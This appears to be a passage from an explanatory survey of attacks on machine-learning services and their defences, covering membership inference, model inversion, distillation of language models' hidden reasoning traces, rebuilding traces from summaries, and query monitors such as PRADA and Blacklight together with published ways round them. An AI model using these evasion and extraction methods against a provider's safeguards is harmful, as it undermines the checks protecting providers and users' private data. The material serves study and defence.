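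In practice, the attacker must send suspicious traffic to query the detector, and other defences may notice it. The attacker would then have to wait for staff to react to learn how the detector classified the traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three exceptions. The organisation may block suspicious traffic automatically, so the attacker can see which messages arrive. The attacker may break into the detector's logs or control panel, which is unlikely. Or the organisation may use a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test in private, although its settings may differ from the target's.

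Attackers who get no feedback can't run the searches described above, but they can still guess. Most detectors look at similar features of the traffic, such as the length of a connection or the amount of data sent, and an experienced attacker can change these without knowing the model. In a 2019 experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues consider very realistic, attackers with no feedback altered the contents of their traffic to shift some of these features, and the detection rate dropped from 99.9% to 70%. In another experiment from that year, attackers who could see the verdicts evaded detection almost 80% of the time, after a few dozen queries each. The experiments used different detectors, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

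Google's phishing filter ran on users' computers as part of the Chrome browser. Researchers could create a web page, visit it and see whether a warning appeared, as often as they liked. They worked out which algorithm and features the filter used, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Apruzzese and colleagues note that this would have been harder if the model had run on a remote server.

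### Recognising a training record

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular disease. The attack works because models tend to give more confident predictions for records they were trained on. A loan model that has partly memorised its training data might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a borrower in that data and 0.80 for a similar person who isn't in it.

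Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to recognise this difference with queries alone. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data similar to the target's, and so knows which records each one has seen. The attacker then uses the shadow models' answers to train another classifier to tell the probabilities for seen records from those for unseen ones. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the answer to this classifier.

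Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they had trained on 10,000 shopping records through Google's and Amazon's services. Half of the records they tested had been in the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. For a model trained on Texas hospital records, accuracy was over 70%.

They also tested what a provider gains by returning less. For another model of shopping data, the attack was 92% accurate with full probabilities and 89% with probabilities rounded to one decimal. With labels alone it was still 66% accurate. Simple arithmetic explains that last figure. An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. With equal numbers of seen and unseen records, the accuracy of this guess is:

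½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

The model labelled about 66% of new records correctly. If it labelled all its training records correctly, the formula gives 67%. A provider has to close the gap between accuracy on training records and on new ones by training a model that performs about equally well on both, because changing the format of the answers can't hide it.

### Distance to the boundary in place of confidence

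*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses evasion to defend against an attacker who identifies training data with a classifier. That classifier takes the model's probabilities as its input, so the provider tries to fool it by changing those probabilities slightly. The provider trains a stand-in for the attacker's classifier and adjusts each answer, without changing the top label, until the stand-in's output no longer indicates whether the record was in the training data. Attacks that used the probabilities as Shokri and colleagues had proposed then did little better than chance.

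*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) measures confidence by a record's distance from the decision boundary instead of by the altered probabilities. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so a training record usually lies further from it than a similar new record. The attacker estimates the distance by running HopSkipJump from the record, as in the search that found a distance of 1.12 from (1, 0). If the distance exceeds a threshold set using a shadow model, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

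Yes/no features in tabular data can't be changed in small steps, so the attacker repeatedly flips a few of them at random and counts how often the label stays the same. With images, the attacker can also send slightly shifted or rotated copies, since the model may have been trained on such copies.

The label-only attacks matched attacks that used full probabilities. MemGuard had no effect on them, because it never changes a label. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only differential privacy and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, prevented the attacks, and both change what the model learns. Masking the scores did increase the number of queries needed, since measuring one distance takes as many queries as an evasion attack, while the original attack needs one query per record.

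An attack's average accuracy can be a misleading measure of its danger. An attack that is right 60% of the time may be slightly better than a coin toss for everyone, or nearly certain about a few people. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) therefore count how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few records that weren't in the training data, such as one in 1,000. Their attack, LiRA, trains many models with the record and many without it, then checks which group's scores on that record are more like the target model's. By this measure, it found about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. A provider who wants to protect every patient should test against this kind of attack, since the few records that stand out most are the easiest to identify.

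### Reconstructing a face from a name

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover what the training data looked like. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked a facial-recognition model that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of 40 people. The attacker starts with a blank image and a name, and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the probability for that name. This is the same slope search used in evasion, but it continues until the image looks like the person. In the best case, people shown the result picked the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

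The result is a typical face for that name, which may not match any photograph in the training data. It reveals something private here because each class contains a single person. If the class were "dog", the attacker would get only a vague picture of a dog.

Fredrikson and colleagues then rounded the probabilities. When they rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack still produced a face, though a poorer one, and when they rounded to the nearest 0.1, it produced nothing. Rounding had flattened the slopes, as it did for the original attack on ReLU networks, and again the attacker didn't adapt.

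*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs faces from a classifier's labels alone. The attacker first trains an image generator on public photographs of other people, so that the search covers only realistic faces. Starting from a face that the classifier labels with the target's name, the attacker tries random variations, notes which ones get a different label, and moves the face away from them. As the face moves deeper into the region labeled with the target's name, it looks more like the target.

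### Membership inference on large models

Membership inference is much harder against large language models. Developers train them on huge collections of text and often use most documents only once or a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model. LiRA also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train many comparable models.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, with models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the attack ranked a random training document above a random new one more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but less than 70% of the time. The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones.

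Some earlier reports of success were misleading. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined tests in which the new documents differed from the training documents in other ways, such as having been written later. Simple methods that looked only at the text, such as checking for dates, beat the published attacks without querying the model.

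The attack by Hayes and colleagues also needs the probabilities the model assigns to the document's tokens. As of 2026, OpenAI's and Google's newest models no longer return these probabilities, so an outsider has to work with the generated text, which reveals less. For classifiers, the noise scheme by Zhu and colleagues provides a proven limit.

The risk is greater when a company takes a large model and trains it further on a small private collection, such as its customers' medical letters. Training may repeat each letter many times, and the attacker may be able to download the original public model. The attacker can then compare the two models' answers to the same letter to see what the extra training changed, without training shadow models from scratch.

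## Hiding a language model's reasoning

A competitor who wants a language model's abilities can train a surrogate on the text the model writes, without the token probabilities that OpenAI and Google have withdrawn. Researchers call this distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the surrogate as the student. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders to distil its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI nevertheless attempted to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

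A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. Suppose a student model is learning multiplication from a teacher model, which answers 48 × 27 with only "1,296". The student has to learn to produce four digits in one go, and this example teaches it little beyond that one product. If the teacher also showed its trace, the student might see "48 × 20 = 960, 48 × 7 = 336, 960 + 336 = 1,296". Each step is easy to imitate, and the same steps work for other pairs of numbers.

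The trace also changes how the student works after training. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A student that has learned to write out intermediate results therefore does more computation on a hard problem, and it can reread those results.

In training, the student predicts each token of the teacher's text in turn, and the attacker adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

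loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and text so far)

Each token to which the student model gave a low probability adds to the loss and so corrects it. A reasoning trace supplies thousands of these corrections, compared with a handful from a bare answer. The DeepSeek-R1 traces used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) averaged about 6,100 tokens; DeepSeek-R1 is an open model. The paper cites earlier studies in which students learned far more from traces than from final answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts training on reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of the attack.

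### Summaries and encrypted records

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI also withholds the trace, which it calls protected reasoning. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the trace can reveal information the final answer leaves out and can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

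Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of 592 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the hidden trace. Customers can learn a trace's length without seeing it because OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many it has billed. In one example, the user asks for the number that makes two vectors parallel. The summary gives the plan (compute both vectors, set them in proportion and solve) but no numbers. The final answer shows the algebra.

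The customer's program has to send the whole conversation back with each new request. If Claude is halfway through a long task, it needs its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier answers. Anthropic therefore attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each reply. The customer's program stores this copy and returns it unchanged, but the customer can't read it.

Nobody can recover the exact trace from a summary, but an attacker doesn't need it for distillation. Any text that leads from the question to the right answer in steps a student model can imitate will work, and there are a great many such texts.

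### The providers' own comparisons

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much worse student models perform when they train on summaries instead of full reasoning traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's result from October 2026. Students trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The student trained on full traces solved 402 problems (80.4%) and the one trained on summaries solved 359 (71.8%), a difference too large to explain by luck on a few problems.

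The share of the gain that summarising removed depends on the student's starting score. If the student started at 70%, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries only 1.8, so summarising removed more than four fifths of the gain. If it started at 40%, the gains were 40.4 and 31.8 points, and summarising removed about a fifth. The final scores differ by 8.6 points either way, but summarising would be a strong defence in the first case and a weak one in the second.

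OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a similar test, and O’Shei (2026) summarises the outcome in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The students trained on coding and defensive security tasks, first by imitating the teacher's text and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose security because the same skills help people defend computer systems and break into them. Students given exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries.

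Both companies present distillation as a safety problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that other developers release distilled models without safeguards to match the models' abilities. The companies also have a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying their products, which is a reason to want outside replications of both results.

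### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

An attacker who receives summaries of a model's reasoning can train on reconstructed traces instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn summaries back into traces, much as other researchers had trained inverters to recover hidden prompts.

The attacker begins with an open model that shows its reasoning, asks it 10,000 questions from a public collection and has another model summarize each reasoning trace. The researchers tuned these summaries to resemble those of their target, GPT-5.4 mini, and got close in length and style. The attacker then trains an inverter to write the full trace from a question, a summary and an answer. Next, the attacker sends 10,000 different questions to the target and uses the inverter to rebuild traces from its replies. Finally, the attacker trains a student model on the questions, the rebuilt traces and the target's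 answers.

To check how well this works, Zhang and colleagues also tried it on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces they could see. The inverter in the table was trained only on traces from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. An overlap of 100 would mean the rebuilt trace used exactly the same tokens as the real one, in any order.

| How the researchers rebuilt the trace | Average length in tokens | Overlap with the real trace |
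|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, given summary and answer | 979 | 35.4 |
| Inverter, given summary and answer | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Inverter, given answer only | 5,434 | 49.0 |

Two long texts about the same problem share many ordinary words, so the overlap scores are a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound. Still, removing the summary would probably not help the provider much, since the inverter's scores fell by less than four points without it. Zhang and colleagues think the scores understate the value of summaries, which give the inverter cues about the steps to take.

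The better test of the rebuilt traces is how well a student model performs after training on them. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's replies. It scored 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers in those replies.

This 36-point difference exaggerates what the student gained. When Meta released the model, it reported a score of 51.9% on the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. The testing conditions may have differed, but the student was probably about as good at these problems before the experiment as after it. Training on summaries seems to have greatly harmed its performance, presumably because it learned to write short plans instead of worked solutions. Training on rebuilt traces avoided this harm. Zhang and colleagues saw similar harm in their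 other student, Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on MATH500 after training on answers alone. They suspect its developers had already optimised it for that benchmark.

The result on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6% after training on rebuilt traces and 19.7% after training on traces from the weak 1.5-billion-parameter model. The attacker in this test already had the weak model's traces, so the comparison shows what querying GPT-5.4 mini added. Most of the roughly 12-point improvement probably came from GPT-5.4 mini's replies. Some may have come from the inverter, which was larger than the model it learned from, but the inverter and the student both started as Qwen2.5-7B, so the inverter had little ability to pass on that the student lacked.

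Training on rebuilt traces sometimes produced better student models than training on real ones. Real traces contain dead ends and reversals, while the inverter tends to write a direct path to an answer it already has.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer with the resources to run a large distillation campaign will probably keep training the student model afterwards. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and the training makes the reasoning behind its correct attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier studies they know of, including an evaluation by Anthropic, tested student models straight after distillation.

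They first compared the two kinds of training on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. An attacker who wants the best model would therefore use distillation as a first step.

The reason shows up in a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

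pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the student already sometimes produces. Suppose that, after distillation, a student trained on full traces solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts, and one trained on rebuilt traces solves it in 10%. The first student is three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But in 16 attempts, the first finds at least one correct solution 99.7% of the time and the second 81% of the time, so both usually produce a correct solution that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

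In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation raised pass@k more when k was large, while reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on the first attempt. The distillation loss helps explain this. It heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student learns to keep using many approaches, including some that fail. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful ones more likely.

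A rough imitation of the teacher's reasoning might therefore be enough. The researchers tested this with a simpler attack than Zhang and colleagues used. They gave the summaries and answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to a weak "expander", a 3-billion-parameter model with no special training, and asked it to write out the reasoning in full. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the results. Because the teacher was open, they could also train another copy of the student on its real traces for comparison. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries had improved about as much as the one trained on full traces.

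This changes how to read the first row of the table above. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their overlap scores that asking an untrained model to rebuild a trace doesn't work well. Javaheri and colleagues also found that such attacks can look ineffective right after distillation, but that this weakness largely disappears with further training.

They then distilled three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries and answers that the providers return. They report that this improved reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that obtain the full hidden traces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw the findings before publication and agreed to their release.

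Javaheri and colleagues conclude from this that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces. A provider could go further and leave steps out of the final answers. This would hinder attackers who want a mathematical proof as training data, but it would also harm researchers who ask for one, because both need every step.

### Weighing the two sets of results

Anthropic and OpenAI found that training on full traces had a clear advantage over training on summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues found almost none. This is partly because the companies used the summaries unchanged, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded them first. Raw summaries can work very badly as training text, as Llama's 16.4% shows. The companies' figures measure protection against an attacker who uses the summaries unchanged, which an adaptive attacker would not do.

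It is unknown whether expansion would have closed Anthropic's 8.6-point gap, and the academic experiments are a poor guide. Javaheri and colleagues could run reinforcement learning after distillation only on students with up to 3 billion parameters. A student that small may be unable to use the details of a trace, so it would learn as much from a rough copy as from the original. Anthropic's student, which scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, was far more capable and may have learned more from the details.

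The difficulty of expanding a summary also depends on the task. For a mathematics solution, a weak model mostly has to fill in algebra, and it can check the result against the final answer. A trace from a software task might record why the model suspected one file and ignored another, or why it abandoned a repair. If the summary omits these reasons, a weak expander can only guess them, although the attacker can also see the commands the model issues and the code it writes.

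OpenAI's result is the more serious challenge to Javaheri and colleagues because the student models also went through reinforcement learning, and those trained on exact traces kept their advantage. That reinforcement learning was light, however, and more of it might have reduced the gap. A determined competitor could do more, but reinforcement learning is already the most expensive part of training after the initial stage, and each attempt at a long software task takes much more computation than an attempt at a mathematics problem. Hiding the trace may therefore protect a model by raising the attacker's computing costs, especially on tasks that require long attempts.

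All these comparisons also depend on the training recipe. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. A result from one teacher and student may not hold for another pair.

A provider shouldn't expect summaries to stop a capable attacker on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Summaries probably do slow distillation on long software and security tasks, but nobody outside the companies has measured by how much. Neither company's reported comparison includes an attacker who rebuilds the traces.

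### Traces that teach badly

A provider who wants to show the reasoning could alter it so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling, which applies the idea behind gradient redirection to text. The provider estimates how training on each possible next token would affect a student, and raises the probability of tokens that would make the student worse.

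Let p be the teacher's usual probability for a token, and let h measure how much training on that token would increase the student's errors. The altered probability is proportional to

p × e^(λh)

where λ sets the strength of the change. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and that λh is 0, 0.5 and 3. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.42, 0.45 and 0.14. A token that the teacher would have written once in 100 times now appears about once in seven.

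As in gradient redirection, the provider calculates h on a stand-in for the attacker's student. Training the stand-in separately on every possible token would take far too long, but a finite difference does the job. The provider makes a second copy of the stand-in and moves its weights a small distance ε in the direction that increases its errors. Then:

h ≈ (log probability in the worse copy − log probability in the original) / ε

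Training on a token makes that token more likely. So if making the stand-in worse also makes a token more likely, training on that token tends to make the stand-in worse. Two runs of the stand-in give h for every token in the vocabulary at once.

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk about the method, Kolter describes a setting at which the teacher model still solved 80% of problems. Student models trained on its altered traces solved about 45%, compared with 62% when the traces were unaltered. Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but it occasionally included odd passages, such as computer message codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expects that attackers could get round the defence, and passages this odd should be easy to filter out.

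The method also harms the teacher, because each altered token becomes part of the text from which the teacher continues. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of poisoning with a student model of half a billion parameters. These cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%, so a teacher that normally solved 80% of problems would solve 72%, 56% or 11%.

Immediately after distillation, all three strengths of poisoning made the student worse. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on traces with low and mild poisoning performed almost as well as the one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the poisoned traces still helped the attacker. The damage may have faded because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and stray codes in the middle of a solution don't contribute to them. Only the strongest poisoning left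 lasting harm, but it also cut the teacher's own score by 86%, which left little for a student to learn from it. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher reason normally and reach its answer, then reword the trace to make it less useful for training. This avoids the main drawback of antidistillation sampling, which is that the teacher has to continue from damaged text. The researchers report that simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting strongly reduced what students learned without making the teacher less accurate.

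Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to plant a watermark in the traces. The provider can later query a suspect model to check whether the watermark has carried over. The watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it could give the provider evidence that a competitor trained on its outputs.

Rewriting needs the same test as antidistillation sampling. A rewritten trace still has to lead a reader to the right answer, so a student model may learn enough from it to solve some problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning could improve it from there. An attacker could also discard the rewritten trace and rebuild one from the question and answer. The provider would need to find out how long a watermark survives reinforcement learning or trace rebuilding before relying on it as evidence.

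### Tying the encrypted record to its conversation

In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the encrypted records that customers hold. Providers have since blocked this attack by checking the circumstances in which a record is sent back, and the service still works for honest customers in most cases.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude's reasoning reaches the customer in an encrypted "thinking block". When the customer's program sends the block back, Anthropic now checks that everything before it is unchanged, including the earlier messages, the developer's instructions and the list of tools Claude may use. If anything differs, the request fails with an error. The developer can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then continues without seeing the reasoning in them.

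A service can detect changes to a conversation with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. It stores the hash of the conversation so far inside the encrypted record. When the customer sends the record back, the service hashes the conversation that came with it and compares the two hashes. Changing even one comma in the conversation gives a different hash, and a customer who can't alter the encrypted record can't update the stored hash to match.

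On several recent Claude models, Anthropic also checks which account sends a thinking block. Only the account that created the block, or one linked to it in the same organisation, can use it again. If another account sends it, Anthropic drops the block and processes the rest of the request. This makes it harder for distillers to continue collected conversations from a new account after Anthropic has banned the old one. It also protects privacy, since a leaked conversation may contain reasoning about its owner's affairs that the owner has never seen.

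Anthropic introduced the first check in stages. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account.

Developers have to change legitimate programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders or swapping tools during a task. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases, such as a service that summarises older messages. Developers who instead let Anthropic drop the thinking blocks may pay for many more output tokens. Those who leave the earlier parts unchanged can save money, because Anthropic can reuse more of its earlier processing.

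O'Shei reports that OpenAI has added a similar rule. If a customer edits an earlier message, the company's interface discards the reasoning that followed it. O'Shei objects to the wider trend towards secrecy, because customers pay for reasoning tokens and use visible reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong.

These checks protect the exact trace but don't stop an attacker from rebuilding traces from summaries and answers, which the provider deliberately sends to every customer. The checks therefore matter most for the long software and security tasks where exact traces seem to have an advantage over rebuilt ones.

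Anthropic reports early evidence that its new methods together have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The figure also reflects measures that detect and ban abusive accounts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. With a reduction of that size, a distiller needs ten to a hundred times the effort to collect the same amount of data.

OpenAI reports that, in its internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract its models' reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who wants 10,000 traces needs about 18,500 attempts at the old rate and 5 million at the new one. An attacker who wants a single trace is less affected, since 1,000 attempts at the new rate have an 86% chance of at least one success. Distillers need traces in bulk, so the lower rate would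 seriously hinder them, and 5 million attempts would also be hard to hide.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) notes that the figures are averages over OpenAI's tests. An attacker can choose the method that works best. If OpenAI had tried 500 methods equally often, and one always succeeded while the other 499 always failed, the average would still be 0.2%. An attacker who found that method would get a trace from every attempt. A provider judging such a defence needs to know how often the best attack succeeds, including attacks that outsiders design after studying the new checks.

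## Limiting and monitoring queries

Labels, rounded scores and summaries reduce what one answer reveals, but an attacker can ask repeatedly, and N answers of at most C bits each can reveal up to N × C bits. Returning only labels therefore just delays the attacker unless the bank also limits the number of queries. If it stops answering after 1,000 queries, the attacker learns at most 1,000 of the 20,020 bits in the loan classifier's parameters.

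Few businesses can cap a customer's total queries, because a good customer may send them for years. Most providers therefore limit the query rate, which controls how long an attack takes. The table shows the effect of a limit of 1,000 queries a day on attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling an ImageNet classifier with Square Attack | 77 on average | under a day |
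| Solving for the loan classifier's parameters from exact probabilities | 1,001 | 2 days |
| Fooling an ImageNet classifier from labels with HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 20 days |
| Extracting a ReLU network with 100,480 parameters from exact outputs | 3 million | 8 years |
| Extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters from labels | at least 5 million | at least 14 years |

The limit defeats the two large extractions, since the provider would probably replace the model before they finished. It hardly affects the other attacks, and it can't protect a yes/no fact about one patient's record, which a single answer could reveal. It also depends on the attacker having only one account. With 24,000 accounts, 5 million queries would take about five hours.

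### Making queries more expensive

Raising prices has little effect when an attack is cheap. Copying Amazon's digit classifier cost $0.07 in 2016. To make the same copy cost $100, Amazon would have had to multiply its price by about 1,400 for every customer.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues make each customer's computer solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer, and give suspicious customers harder puzzles. The computer tries one number after another until it finds one that, combined with a given text, produces a hash starting with enough zero bits. Each extra zero bit required doubles the average number of tries, while the provider can check a solution in one step.

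The provider sets each puzzle's difficulty by estimating how much the account has already learned. It trains many separate models on different parts of the training data and has them vote on each input. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and reveals little about it. A split vote counts as a larger leak. Accounts that accumulate more leakage than expected get harder puzzles. In the researchers' tests, this raised the computation needed for extraction by up to 100 times, while ordinary users' computation at most about doubled. The answers don't change, so honest users lose no accuracy.

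An attacker can avoid the harder puzzles by opening more accounts. Suppose each query requires a puzzle that takes one second to solve for an account's first 1,000 queries, and the time doubles with each further 1,000. Sending 10,000 queries from one account then takes about 12 days of computing, but splitting them evenly across ten accounts cuts the total to less than three hours. The method therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

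### Detecting artificial inputs

Many early extraction attacks used artificial inputs. An attacker might start with a few real photographs and make thousands of variants by shifting every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks each account's query history for signs of such inputs. For each new query, it finds the most similar earlier query that received the same label and records the distance between the two.

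Ordinary photographs give distances that roughly follow a bell curve, such as 3.1, 7.4, 5.6 and 4.8. The attacker's fixed shift produces nearly the same distance each time, such as 5.0, 5.0, 4.9 and 5.0. PRADA uses a standard statistical test to measure how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, it detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false alarms.

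An adaptive attacker can send real photographs instead. Tang and colleagues' attacker trained good surrogates on 50,000 ordinary pictures, and PRADA would find no fixed shift in such queries. An attacker who needs artificial inputs could mix in harmless queries until the distances look normal, or divide the inputs among several accounts so that each has too short a history to test. Cheng and colleagues point out that most defences against extraction, like PRADA, rely on an attacker's inputs looking different from the model's normal ones.

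### Detecting near-duplicates

Evasion attacks leave a clearer pattern, because they send many slightly altered copies of one image. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing each account's queries and raising an alarm when a new query is too similar to the closest earlier ones. They called this defence stateful because the provider's response depends on earlier queries as well as the current one. They also described a way round it called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by rotating or brightening the image, so that the detector doesn't recognise it as a copy.

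Blacklight, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, compares queries across all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. It first rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes. It then cuts the image into short overlapping strings of pixels, hashes each string and keeps a small selection of the hashes as a fingerprint. Two images that differ in only a few places share most of their strings and so most of their hashes. If a new fingerprint shares too many hashes with a stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. It detected all eight attacks that Li and colleagues tried, often after a handful of queries, and none of the attacks could finish when it rejected the detected queries.

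A year later, Feng and colleagues broke Blacklight and similar detectors by using their rejections as a second oracle (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). An attacker can send an image, then a copy with random noise added, and see whether the service rejects the copy. A binary search over the amount of noise finds roughly how different two queries must be to get past the detector. The attacker then runs an ordinary evasion attack with steps of at least that size, drawing a new random direction whenever the service rejects a query.

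Feng and colleagues added this strategy to six common attacks. Against recent stateful defences, the attacks' success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets, within reasonable query budgets. Longer steps give rougher estimates of the slope or boundary, as they did with noisy inputs, but the attacks still worked.

A stricter detector, which rejects images that are less alike, could also reject those of honest customers, who may send frames from one video or several photographs of the same damaged car. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. The detectors also compare new queries only with recent ones, so an attacker might wait until the provider has discarded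 the earlier images.

Another option is to hide the detector's decisions. If the provider answers suspicious queries normally and closes the account a day later, the attacker can't measure how similar two queries can be before the detector flags them. But the attacker also gets a day of correct answers, which is plenty for an attack that needs 77 queries.

### Karchmer's limit

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer shows that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, there are models for which no detector of the same kind as PRADA and Blacklight can be secure, however well it is designed.

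The theorem covers efficient defences that judge customers only by the inputs they send. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers before they can reconstruct the model. A useful defence must be both. Karchmer proves that if a decision tree of moderate size can compute the model, no efficient defence of this kind that satisfies a basic form of completeness is also sound.

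The proof uses covert learning, a technique that Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The attacker disguises the inputs that would reveal the model, so that the whole list looks like an honest customer's random inputs. The attacker keeps the key to the disguise and uses it to work out the model from the answers. To catch this attacker reliably, a detector would have to tell the disguised inputs from random ones.

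That task is infeasible if the problem of learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, a secret picks out some positions in a list of bits. The solver sees many random lists and learns for each whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of these answers are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if every answer were correct, but with errors the best known methods are extremely slow for long secrets. Karchmer assumes that no method is fast enough to be practical.

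The theorem rules out a general proof of security for detectors that look only at inputs, even for models as simple as decision trees. Such detectors may still catch some real attacks. Covert queries imitate random inputs, but real loan applications aren't random lists of yes/no answers, and the attack may need more queries than a provider allows. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that change the answers or check who is asking.

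### The campaigns of 2026

Companies accused of distilling language models had a simpler way to send natural-looking queries: forwarding their customers' questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek passed some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' output, and saved exchanges for training. Ordinary people wrote these requests, so a detector that checked only the wording would have treated them as ordinary questions.

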